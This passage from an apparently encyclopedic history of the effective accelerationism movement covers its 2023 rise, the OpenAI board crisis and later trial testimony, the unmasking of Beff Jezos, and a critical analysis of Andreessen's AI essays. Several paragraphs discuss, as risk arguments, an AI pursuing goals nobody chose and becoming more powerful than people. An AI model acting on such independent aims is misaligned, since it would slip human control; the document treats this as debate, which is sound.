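They spent much of the rest of the conversation on who would control AI. Someone had just leaked the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission. Masad called the leak "amazing". Andreessen predicted a long contest between organizations that locked their models down and "renegade kids" who unlocked them. bayeslord worried more about hardware. He argued that a government could restrict AI by controlling the few factories that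 can make advanced chips, or by requiring a licence to train a model.

Andreessen also told a story about Lenin, whom he described as a crank writing articles that nobody read until the German government put him on a train to Russia in 1917. He meant it as a warning about writers on AI safety and governments that back them. A similar warning could also apply to the two pseudonymous bloggers who had just won over Andreessen, one of the richest investors in California.

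When Andreessen asked what might make the dispute violent, bayeslord disavowed all physical violence in e/acc's name. Jezos said that e/acc people and effective altruists went to some of the same parties and had interesting conversations. Masad thought the movement was still "kind of a nerdy thing". He said it lacked, and needed, an image as catchy as the machine that turns on its makers.

### From a podcast to a nightclub

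On 11 March 2023 the two founders, still anonymous, appeared on the technology podcast Moment of Zen in an episode titled *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). The episode ran for more than two hours and included a segment on objections to e/acc and a roughly 18-minute segment on the case for AI safety. The title presented e/acc as one side of a debate, though its founding notes were only eight months old and its opponents had been publishing for nearly twenty years.

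Journalists were slower to take e/acc seriously. In *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 New York Times column, Kevin Roose recalled hearing about it about a year earlier and dismissing it as a "fringe novelty". He began to reconsider when Andreessen and other well-known figures turned up in its Spaces.

Other coverage also focused on the famous names. Business Insider ran an article on 28 July 2023 whose headline called e/acc an "obscure theory" that Andreessen had embraced. In September The Irish Times (2023) reported that the tag had begun "popping up in user profiles" and named Andreessen and Tan. On 7 October the technology business publication The Information ran an article with "It's a Cult" in its headline. These outlets presented e/acc as a strange new belief among powerful investors, and introduced the founders' ideas to explain the investors' profiles.

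Even jokes by powerful people could look like endorsements. In 2022 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replied to one of Jezos's tweets with "you cannot out-accelerate me". He did not call himself e/acc, and in May 2023 he asked the US Senate to regulate his industry, but The Free Press still described him as the movement's "poster boy".

On 6 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference, hundreds of people filled a three-storey nightclub in San Francisco for a party called "Keep AI Open". Verdon's company co-sponsored it. Roose describes a mostly young, mostly male crowd dancing under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Another sign paired a diagram of a neural network with "Come and Take It", a slogan American gun owners use to defy anyone who might confiscate their weapons. According to Dodds, Grimes, who was the DJ, told people that she deeply disagreed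 with e/acc's ideas and wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage discussion.

Roose called the evening a "coming-out bash of sorts". It showed that the movement could fill a room, but it is hard to know how many guests came for the philosophy, because a pop star had given the event free publicity and it fell on the night of a large AI conference nearby. Pandey organized a smaller gathering of about 65 people, including founders and investors, which is better evidence of who was interested.

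### The OpenAI board crisis

Eleven days after the party, on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Unusually, the board of a non-profit controlled the company, a business worth tens of billions of dollars. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and by the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The board gave little explanation at first, so onlookers offered their own. Andreessen responded on Twitter with "e/acc". About eight hours after the firing, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Jezos predicted that nobody would trust "doomers" again. By Sunday, Fortune (2023) was writing about accelerationists and doomers, and The Free Press later described an "ideological contest" that had ended with "the e/accs" in control.

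This reading had some basis. Two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. OpenAI's charter put the interests of humanity ahead of profit, and Altman had been selling products faster than some colleagues liked.

But those involved have described the decision differently. Someone familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds in early 2024 that the directors' main concern was that Altman was concentrating power and escaping their supervision, and that existential risk had played little part.

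More details emerged in May 2026, when a court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the directors cited "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Newsday reported. She said a starting point was when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and leading AI researcher, confided his concerns. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

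According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them, and she questioned whether they could meaningfully oversee the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Fear of powerful AI would have given a director an extra reason to insist on an honest chief executive, but someone who had never heard of effective altruism could have had the same complaint.

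These witnesses had reasons to prefer their version, since a board that fires someone for dishonesty looks better than one that nearly destroys a company over a philosophical theory. Altman has also denied trying to manipulate the board, though he conceded being "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it. But Sutskever and Murati were senior executives, not outsiders from EA philanthropy, and their accounts agree with the directors' on the main point.

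The other half of the story has even less support. E/acc had no representative on the board and played no part in bringing Altman back. The Free Press quoted an unnamed source who claimed that almost all the employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". But many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving, and employees could support Altman without sharing e/acc's beliefs. One of the new board's three members, Adam D'Angelo, had voted to fire Altman.

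That interpretation still made e/acc famous. Émile Torres's Truthdig article that December, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, found little about the movement in the popular media and said that Altman's return had given it a "burst of momentum". Citation Needed also says the phrase entered the mainstream during the crisis. Newspapers needed a name for the side opposing the effective altruists and could use the one e/acc already had.

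### Forbes identifies Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, Forbes reported that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran an AI hardware start-up. The reporter, Emily Baker-White, published his name against his wishes.

Part of the evidence was a comparison of recordings of Jezos with recordings of Verdon, which the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver carried out. It produced a likelihood ratio of nearly three million. Such a ratio compares two probabilities:

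LR = P(E | Verdon) / P(E | someone else)

E is the similarity between the recordings. The numerator is the probability of finding that similarity if Verdon is the speaker in both, and the denominator is the probability of finding it if Jezos is somebody else. The odds that Jezos is Verdon are this ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone compared the voices, so a ratio of three million does not by itself mean that the odds are three million to one.

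If an investigator knew only that Jezos was one of 100,000 people, the odds that he was Verdon would start at about 1 to 100,000. The voice evidence would raise them to about 30 to 1, or 97%, and other clues pointing to Verdon would raise them much further. The likelihood ratio for the voice evidence also depends on the quality of the recordings and on how well the analysts know the range of other people's voices, so its exact size deserves little weight. Verdon removed the doubt in an interview with Forbes, where he called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and said that algorithms amplified the intensity of his online character.

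Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest. Mike Solana objected the next day in his newsletter, Pirate Wires (2023). He wrote that Verdon had little power, an early-stage company and 50,000 followers, and had granted the interview under "extreme emotional duress". Solana suspected that the article's real targets were Andreessen and Tan. Others made the same complaint on Twitter. One contributor to the site's crowd-sourced fact-checking system drafted a note calling the report "doxing", which means publishing someone's identifying details without consent. A copy in the Birdwatch Archive shows that another participant rated the note helpful.

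Verdon had a good reason to use a pseudonym while he worked at Google, since what he wrote might have gotten him fired. But by late 2023 he had left and was running a company that could gain from the policies Jezos promoted. Readers needed to know who he was to take that interest into account, which seems a better reason for naming him than the extremity of his views. Solana's point about influence is also hard to reconcile with his own description of Jezos as the movement's "unofficial leader". Followers who wanted politicians and investors to listen to Jezos could hardly claim that he was too minor for a reporter to cover.

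Exposure did Verdon little visible harm. He posted a photograph under his real name the next day and soon announced $14.1 million in funding for his company. On 29 December he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, which introduced him as the creator of e/acc. Roose thought the report had removed some of the movement's mystique without dampening its followers' enthusiasm. bayeslord, whose real name Forbes did not reveal, had argued that obscurity protected the idea when it was new, but by December 2023 the movement had enough powerful supporters that it no longer needed that protection.

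### Raimondo's warning

The day after the Forbes report, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. She linked a Silicon Valley view she called "effective acceleration" to Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous," she said, as quoted in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*.

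She got the name slightly wrong and mentioned the subject only briefly in a talk mostly about China. The Japan Times (2023) described her remarks that week as "grim warnings" about technological competition and the steps America would take to protect itself. She wanted to stop China from catching up in AI and American companies from being reckless with it. The National Interest described a tension between these aims, since a country that wants to stay ahead has to keep developing the technology.

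Her words still mattered to e/acc because her department had duties under President Biden's new executive order on AI. Eighteen months after e/acc began as a joke among a handful of people in all-night Twitter conversations, a cabinet member was treating it as a position the government had to reject. Roose reported that e/acc's followers took warnings from Washington as a sign they had "trolled the right people".

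### How large the movement was

No reliable count of e/acc's followers seems to exist. The available numbers measure attention, and they measure it in different ways.

| Measure | Figure | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of Beff Jezos, 2 December 2023 | 50,000 | Pirate Wires | How many agreed with him |
| Followers shortly after the Forbes report | 67,100 | Studio Dirt | How many had come out of curiosity |
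| Largest audiences for Spaces, late 2023 | up to 10,000 | The Free Press | The size of an ordinary audience |
| "Keep AI Open" party | hundreds | Roose | How many came for the music |
| Pandey's gathering | about 65 | Dodds | Whether others like it took place |

If both follower counts are right, the account grew by about a third around the time of the report. But Solana's figure is a round number from a friend who wanted Verdon to look unimportant, and Studio Dirt did not date its count. Journalists, critics and effective altruists also followed Jezos to see what he would say next.

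A monthly count of profiles carrying the tag would be more informative. It could show whether the tag spread before or after Andreessen adopted it, and how many people later dropped it. It would still include people who used the tag ironically and miss supporters who never used it. Twitter made such counts harder in the first half of 2023, just as the movement was taking off, by ending researchers' free access to its data. Google's public search statistics are a poor substitute because they only show interest in a term relative to its own peak, and a peak during the OpenAI crisis would mostly reflect people looking up what e/acc meant.

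Researchers could also map who follows whom. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) did this and identified 349 accounts as pro-AI activists and 588 as anti-AI activists. It calculated a clustering coefficient for each group, which measures how often two accounts connected to the same account are also connected to each other. The coefficient was 0.54 for the pro-AI group and 0.56 for the anti-AI group, so the two were about equally close-knit. A similar study of e/acc could test whether it was a real community or a crowd around a few celebrities. The Bluesky figures cannot settle that, because they describe a different site three years later and group accounts by activism, regardless of the label they use.

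The New Atlantis cites an informal Twitter poll in which self-described effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. The respondents were self-selected, so the result is at best weak evidence that the movement had not yet taken a side in party politics.

E/acc had no membership list, elected officers, dues or agreed set of demands. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, looked for allies in it and told Dodds that he found no "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". He exaggerated a little, since there were parties and hackathons, but no one could negotiate or endorse a bill on e/acc's behalf. Its size was also hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours could estimate how many people worked on existential risk from AI because most of them did so as a job, whereas few e/acc followers were employed in the movement.

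Supporters were proud of this looseness, and the movement's own wiki called Jezos "the primary leader of the leaderless movement". But he ran the shop, and his company helped pay for the party. Peter S. Park, an AI researcher and safety campaigner, told Roose that e/acc was a "dangerous unaccountable ideology". Whether or not it was dangerous, it was unaccountable, because no one had the authority to correct a follower who went too far or to say which of the founders' claims a supporter had to accept. Anyone with a large enough audience could therefore define e/acc for the public, and Andreessen's audience was far larger than Verdon's.

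## Andreessen's two essays of 2023

On 6 June 2023 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm Andreessen founded with Ben Horowitz, posted his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". It posted his second, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", on 16 October. Most of the June essay responds to people who are afraid of AI. The manifesto is shorter but covers energy, population, economics and heroism as well as AI, and in it he calls slowing AI "a form of murder".

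Andreessen published the June essay a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and three weeks after Altman asked the Senate to regulate his industry. He told Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Fortune (Shin, 2023).

### Five fears about AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He expects it to give every child an endlessly patient tutor, speed up science and economic growth, and reduce deaths in war by giving commanders better advice. He calls its development a moral obligation. He then considers five fears about AI, rejecting four and accepting one.

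Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, but AI did not evolve. It is mathematics and code, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, because the people who hold it do not say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near.

But a machine can pursue an objective without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it takes the opponent's queen when that improves its position. Engineers train language models to reduce a measure of error, and nobody chooses all the behaviors a model picks up. Andreessen leaves this objection out of the essay's pages on killer AI, but he took it up in a podcast episode about the essay, Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*. The episode has a segment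 of about seven minutes on runaway AI and the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that great intelligence can go with almost any goal.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered the June essay, focusing on Andreessen's assurance that people will control what they build. Patel pointed out that the scientists who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down, and that AI could become more powerful than any human. A defender of Andreessen can reply that reactors exist and can be studied, while an AI with aims of its own was still hypothetical in 2023. That is a reason to demand evidence from people who predict disaster. But Andreessen also predicts that no AI will ever acquire such aims, and he does not say what evidence would prove him wrong.

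Andreessen spends more space on the motives of people who worry about AI. He suggests that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to advertise their own importance, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult whose donors until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried. Even if all of this were true, AI could still be dangerous. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, criticizes him for psychoanalyzing worried people instead of answering them.

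Andreessen draws on the fights over social media moderation to answer the fear that AI will ruin society. He concedes that every platform must restrict something, such as incitement to violence. But he writes that once a system of restriction exists, officials and activists will keep demanding more restrictions. He argues that censoring AI would be worse than censoring Facebook because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything". This is a serious worry about government power, but he weakens it by treating "AI alignment" as a new name for content moderation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already using "aligning superintelligence" in 2014 to mean keeping a powerful system from acting against human interests.

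On jobs, Andreessen uses a textbook economic argument. Machines raise productivity, which lowers prices. Customers spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire people to make them. Anyone who expects mass unemployment is therefore assuming a fixed amount of work, a mistake known as the lump of labour fallacy. This argument describes the past two centuries fairly well, but it is less reassuring in the extreme case he also considers, in which AI replaces all existing human labour. He says entrepreneurs would then hire "as many people and AI as they could". But if software that costs $2 an hour can do everything a clerk does in an hour, no employer has a reason to pay the clerk more than that, however much new demand appears. The argument therefore does not show that work will pay enough to live on, even though there may always be work.

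Andreessen rejects the fear of inequality because, he argues, the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. His example is Elon Musk, who began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper cars, "becoming the richest man in the world as a result". Electric cars did spread, as did mobile phones and search engines, but the example also shows that a product can reach millions of people while making one man extraordinarily rich.

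Andreessen accepts one fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already forbid hacking and bioweapons, and using AI for defence. He considers a ban hopeless because AI consists of "math and code" that anyone can learn. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, asks who would do the defending. He notes that cyberdefence and protection against disease are largely the work of governments, which Andreessen otherwise wants to keep out.

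Andreessen also wants government involved in competing with China. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI and spread its methods of surveillance abroad, and he borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." His plan would let large companies, start-ups and open-source developers build AI as fast as they can, with neither obstacles nor government help for start-ups. Yet its last point calls for the full power of companies, scientists and governments "in concert" to achieve Western dominance. Patel objected to the China argument for a different reason. He wrote that much of the harm from China developing advanced AI first would come from its giving no thought to alignment, a concern Andreessen had just dismissed. Patel may be wrong about China, since an authoritarian state has good reason to want AI that obeys it.

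### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Yandle's example was the laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists made the moral case for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to shut for the day, and they never had to meet the Baptists.

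Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could be catastrophic. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks then grew much larger. Fortune (2023) quoted him in July saying that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody can enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people".

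Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A reporting rule that costs a company $5 million a year is trivial for Google but ruinous for a start-up with ten employees, so a large company can welcome it. Altman's request for regulation in May 2023 made it reasonable to suspect large AI companies of this motive.

But the theory explains who supports a rule, not whether the rule is good. Existing drug companies benefit from the cost of clinical trials, for example, but few people conclude that the trials should end. Andreessen half admits the distinction when he writes that the Baptists lose "even when the Baptists are right". If they are right, the sensible response is to write a better rule, such as one that applies only to the few companies able to spend enormous sums on training a model.

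The theory also applies to people who oppose regulation. Companies can profit when governments leave them alone, and they too find sincere allies, such as believers in free markets or free speech. A venture capitalist who has invested in AI start-ups stands to gain if no law burdens them. Andreessen says that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and Jacobs objects that he never applies this test to himself. Jacobs also followed one of Andreessen's links for people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford report that identified many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

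### The manifesto's chain of argument

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is a series of declarations, most of which begin "We believe", whereas the June essay has a thesis and objections. The declarations still form a connected argument. Andreessen starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that societies which stop growing turn to fighting over what they have. He argues that growth can come only from a larger population, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth.

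Andreessen then argues that markets direct technology best. Producers learn from prices what people want, and customers punish sellers who get it wrong. He cites Hayek against central planning. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to Nick Land. Falling prices leave people with money to spend, their spending creates demand, and entrepreneurs meet it with new inventions. The machine runs on intelligence and energy, each of which can be used to produce more of the other, and he wants to drive both "to infinity". He sees AI as the largest available addition to intelligence, so he argues that slowing it would slow everything else, including cures for disease.

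The opening steps of his argument are close to standard economics. Most economists would add investment in machines and buildings to his three sources of growth, but they would agree that investment without new ideas eventually brings smaller and smaller returns. His argument also has an implicit strength, since ideas come from people and a shrinking population should in time produce fewer of them, unless machines can do some of the research.

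Andreessen's step from technology to free markets is weaker, and several of his own examples count against it. He says, for instance, that the Green Revolution solved starvation and the internet solved isolation. But foundations and governments paid for much of the Green Revolution, and the US Defense Department financed the network that became the internet. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen helped create the Mosaic web browser at the University of Illinois. The computing centre where he worked on it was publicly funded. Markets spread these inventions very well but did not produce them alone, and Andreessen does say that market wealth should pay for basic research.

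Andreessen is also serious about "to infinity" when he writes about energy. He wants to raise everyone to the rich world's level of consumption and then multiply it by a thousand, mainly with nuclear power. An American uses energy at an average rate of about 9 kilowatts, so eight billion people using a thousand times as much would need roughly 72,000 terawatts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. For comparison, the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Reactors on that scale would warm the planet by something like 30°C even without emitting any carbon. Most of the industry could move into space, and Andreessen does hope people will settle other planets, but cleaner energy does not remove all limits on energy use on Earth.

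### Whether innovators keep 2%

Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that creators of technology capture about 2% of its economic value and society gets the other 98%. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The number comes from Nordhaus's 2004 working paper, "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy". Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns from innovating, beyond the normal return on its investment. Nordhaus estimated them for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives his result as about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation.

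Two estimates produce that result. Innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain, and then rivals copy them, so that their extra profits fade by about 20% a year. A simplified version of the calculation shows how 7% becomes 2%. Suppose an invention yields the same benefit every year for ever:

share kept = α × r / (r + λ)

Here α is the share the innovator captures at the start, λ is the rate at which that share fades, and r is the discount rate, which makes a later dollar worth less than an earlier one. With α = 7%, λ = 20% and r = 9%, the innovator keeps 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or about 2.2%. With a discount rate of 5%, it would keep 1.4%. The low figure depends heavily on competition reducing profits over time. A company that could hold off its rivals, so that its share faded by only 2% a year, would keep 5.7%, starting from the same 7%.

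Andreessen reports Nordhaus's figure accurately, but 2.2% is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and it does not predict what share AI companies will keep. Nordhaus was partly interested in whether investors had overvalued internet companies. NBER describes his test case, in which new-economy firms keep 90% of the surplus they create. That assumption could explain a $6 trillion rise in their value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, but the historical figure of 2.2% makes it look implausible. An investor who treated that figure as a forecast for AI would be wary of paying high prices for AI companies.

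The surplus is also an economic measure based on productivity and profits, so it leaves out many harms, such as pollution that no one pays for or deaths that never appear in a company's accounts. An innovator who collects a small part of the benefit may bear an equally small part of these harms. An AI company that caused a disaster could lose at most everything it owned, however many other people suffered. Companies may therefore take too little care because of the same gap between private and public gains that Andreessen celebrates.

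Free-market economists noticed the estimate as soon as it appeared. In Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), Don Boudreaux was amazed that society pays only $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation, and asked why innovators work for so little. He found one answer in Nordhaus: they are too optimistic about their chances. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) took the figure as a sign that people invest too little in new ideas. If so, the figure supports prizes and public research money at least as well as it supports leaving companies alone.

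This does not make innovators philanthropists, because a philanthropist chooses to give, whereas these firms would keep the other 98% of the value if competitors let them. Andreessen must know the difference, since a few paragraphs earlier he quotes Adam Smith's remark that dinner does not come from the "benevolence of the butcher". A more defensible claim is that innovators usually do much more good than they are paid for, whatever their motives. That is a strong argument for innovation, even without calling it philanthropy.

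### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because someone stopped the AI that would have saved them from existing. He gives car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as examples of causes of death that AI can fix.

Delay can certainly kill. If a vaccine will save a thousand people a week, a regulator who spends an unnecessary month on paperwork costs about four thousand lives. People who want to slow AI ought to count such losses. But they want to slow it because they think it might cause a catastrophe, so the losses on that side need counting too. Let d be the number of lives AI would save each year, T the length of the delay in years, N the number of people alive, and Δp the amount by which the delay reduces the probability that AI kills everyone. Delay then saves lives on balance if:

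Δp × N > d × T

The following figures are illustrative and forecast nothing. They take a delay of one year and a population of eight billion.

| Lives AI would save each year | Reduction in risk at which delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 million (close to the number who die on the world's roads) | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 million | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |
| 60 million (roughly all deaths from every cause) | 0.75%, or 1 in 133 |

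Even if AI would end all death the moment it arrived, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Andreessen's claim holds for "any deceleration" only if slowing down has practically no effect on that risk or increases it. In June he had called the danger a category error, which implies there is no risk to reduce. He also believes that slowing down would help China, in which case delay could both lose lives and raise the risk of extinction. The murder charge adds no support to these arguments, and a reader who rejects them has no reason to accept it.

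The calculation does not show that a pause would be wise either, because nobody knows whether six months without larger models would reduce the risk by 1%, by a millionth or not at all. Someone who can choose any small probability can justify almost any delay. Two people who value every life equally can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about Δp, the reduction in risk.

Andreessen's later view of the pace of change weakens the argument that slowing AI would cause deaths. In the April 2026 a16z podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he argued that both utopians and doomers overestimate how fast things will change in a messy world of eight billion people. If hospitals and car makers take years to adopt AI, then fewer lives would be lost to a short pause in building larger models, because doctors and engineers would still be learning to use the models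 they had.

"Murder" is a strange word for delaying a life-saving invention, since a murderer intends a death. If everyone who causes such a delay is a murderer, the charge might cover an investor who finances a video game when the same engineers could have worked on a cancer drug. It would certainly cover the people who require drugs to pass safety tests, even though those tests also save lives.

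### Machines that work for people

The manifesto has much in common with the notes that Jezos and bayeslord had published fifteen months earlier. They called capitalism "a form of intelligence", and Andreessen uses the same phrase for the market economy. They defended variance against planners, and he believes in "embracing variance". He writes that the techno-capital machine makes natural selection work on ideas. He also says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately propelling technology forward. 404 Media pointed out that he had linked to the movement's two anonymous leaders and echoed their language.

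In the manifesto, Andreessen leaves out the effective accelerationists' physics, as he had when he talked to them in March. He values growth because it makes people richer and freer. By that standard, a critic can fairly ask whether a particular technology will make people better off.

He also disagrees with the post-humanists about who should benefit. He writes that "All the machines work for us" and that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He hopes the population will reach 50 billion or more. Jezos, by contrast, expected intelligence to leave the human body behind, and Land, from whom Andreessen took the machine's name, described capitalism as a process that would eliminate humanity.

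Andreessen does not explain what would keep the "techno-capital machine" serving people if they stopped being its main customers and workers, and he wants fewer of the rules that stop companies from hurting them. Both founders of e/acc could agree with him on near-term policy while hoping for a different long-term outcome. They could support the manifesto without settling that difference, which helps explain how the alliance held together.

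### Enemies and patron saints

Near the end, Andreessen writes, "We have enemies", and adds that they are bad ideas, not bad people. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under the names existential risk, sustainability, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for investors), the Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth and "the limits of growth".

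The ideas and groups Andreessen lists do not belong to one campaign. Advocates of de-growth want rich economies to shrink, whereas the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015, include economic growth and affordable energy. Trust and safety staff remove fraud and child abuse images from websites. Risk management is an ordinary department in any bank. Many people who study existential risk from AI share Andreessen's hopes for technology and would object to being listed with de-growth. He says that many of the groups' ideas derive from communism, but offers no evidence that the groups cooperate or have a common origin. He also says that opponents of civilian nuclear power invented the precautionary principle, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s.

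Andreessen lists existential risk first and also names "deceleration" as an enemy. But the six decades he describes began around 1963, long before anyone was paying for AI safety research. His quarrel with environmentalists and cautious institutions is much older than e/acc, and the dispute over AI gave him a new opponent.

The manifesto closes with 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whom Andreessen recommends "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The first two are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, because the list is in alphabetical order by first name and a computer sorts the @ sign before any letter. The third is another Twitter account, @PessimistsArc, which collects old panics about new technology. Jacobs asked where that collection includes the people whose warnings turned out to be right. The inclusion of @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord mattered because it placed two pseudonymous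 posters beside Nobel laureates on the website of one of the world's best-known investment firms.

The other saints are an odd mix. John Galt is a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Nordhaus won his Nobel prize for the economics of climate change and has argued for decades that governments should tax carbon, a position close to "sustainability". The list also includes Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the *Futurist Manifesto* in 1909 and later supported Mussolini. Andreessen adapts a passage in which Marinetti praises struggle and aggression, without naming him, and replaces "poetry" with "technology".

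### Reactions and the defence

New York Times columnist Ezra Klein called the manifesto's outlook "reactionary futurism". The phrase fits the passages about conquering dragons and becoming "technological supermen", in which Andreessen wants future technology and an older, tougher kind of character. It fits less well where he says that technology is open to anyone, whatever their race or sex, and that markets should pay for social welfare.

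Fortune (2023) observed in October that both essays had cheerful titles but consisted largely of attacks on Andreessen's ideological opponents. It described the manifesto as a political tract in defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. The manifesto names socialism, regulatory capture and bureaucracy as enemies, which makes it political by any ordinary standard, although Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) expressed respect for him as a thinker but said he had "jumped the shark" near the end of the manifesto. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had invited him to a forum on AI to be held eight days after the manifesto appeared.

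Others were delighted. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, published in Faster, Please!, that he had yet to find a sentence, "or even a word", he disagreed with. His enthusiasm came from a tradition of pro-growth conservatism that had little to do with e/acc.

Andreessen and Horowitz defended the manifesto on their own podcast on 21 October, five days after it appeared. In *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023), they took questions from listeners on X (formerly Twitter), presented the manifesto as a challenge to pessimism about technology, and argued that technology could improve daily life and help marginalized communities. The firm has stood by the essay since, and in January 2026 it reissued the episode as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*,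 under the label "Perennial".

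## "Doomer", "decel" and the people who refused two sides

When Andreessen complained in June 2023 that safety researchers were "paid to be doomers", the word "doomer" was nearly twenty years old. In the mid-2000s it circulated on internet forums about peak oil, the point when world oil production would begin to decline permanently. Doomers were the members who expected industrial society to collapse soon afterwards. Some of them stored food and learned to farm, and many called themselves doomers.

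"Doomer" took on a new meaning in 2018 on the message board 4chan, where users were drawing variants of a sad cartoon face and giving them names that rhymed with "boomer". Their Doomer was a man in his early twenties, with a black beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. Climate writers meanwhile used the word for anyone who thought it was too late to prevent catastrophe. By the time people applied it to AI, it suggested depression and surrender, which poorly describes people who raise money and draft laws because they think a disaster can be prevented.

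"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". Engineers and maternity nurses had long used it for "deceleration", but online it sounds like "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", a subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a sex life. The resemblance was probably deliberate. In the Twitter Space that Andreessen joined in early March 2023, according to the attendee's notes on diyhpl.us, Jezos complained of a "decel psyop" (an organized effort to manipulate people's beliefs) and warned against letting "doomercel" people control search engines and ChatGPT.

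The first use of either word about AI is hard to date. Jezos presented "decel psyop" as a phrase his circle already used, so the term must be older than that conversation, and earlier uses may have been in unrecorded Spaces or deleted tweets. "Doomer" probably entered the dispute in 2022. That April, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer expected anyone to solve alignment and that people should help humanity die with more dignity, and LessWrong users argued about doom for months.

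The accusation is older than the words "doomer" and "decel". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

### From an estimate to a character

A critic who calls someone a doomer for giving AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is talking about her state of mind rather than asking where the 10% came from.

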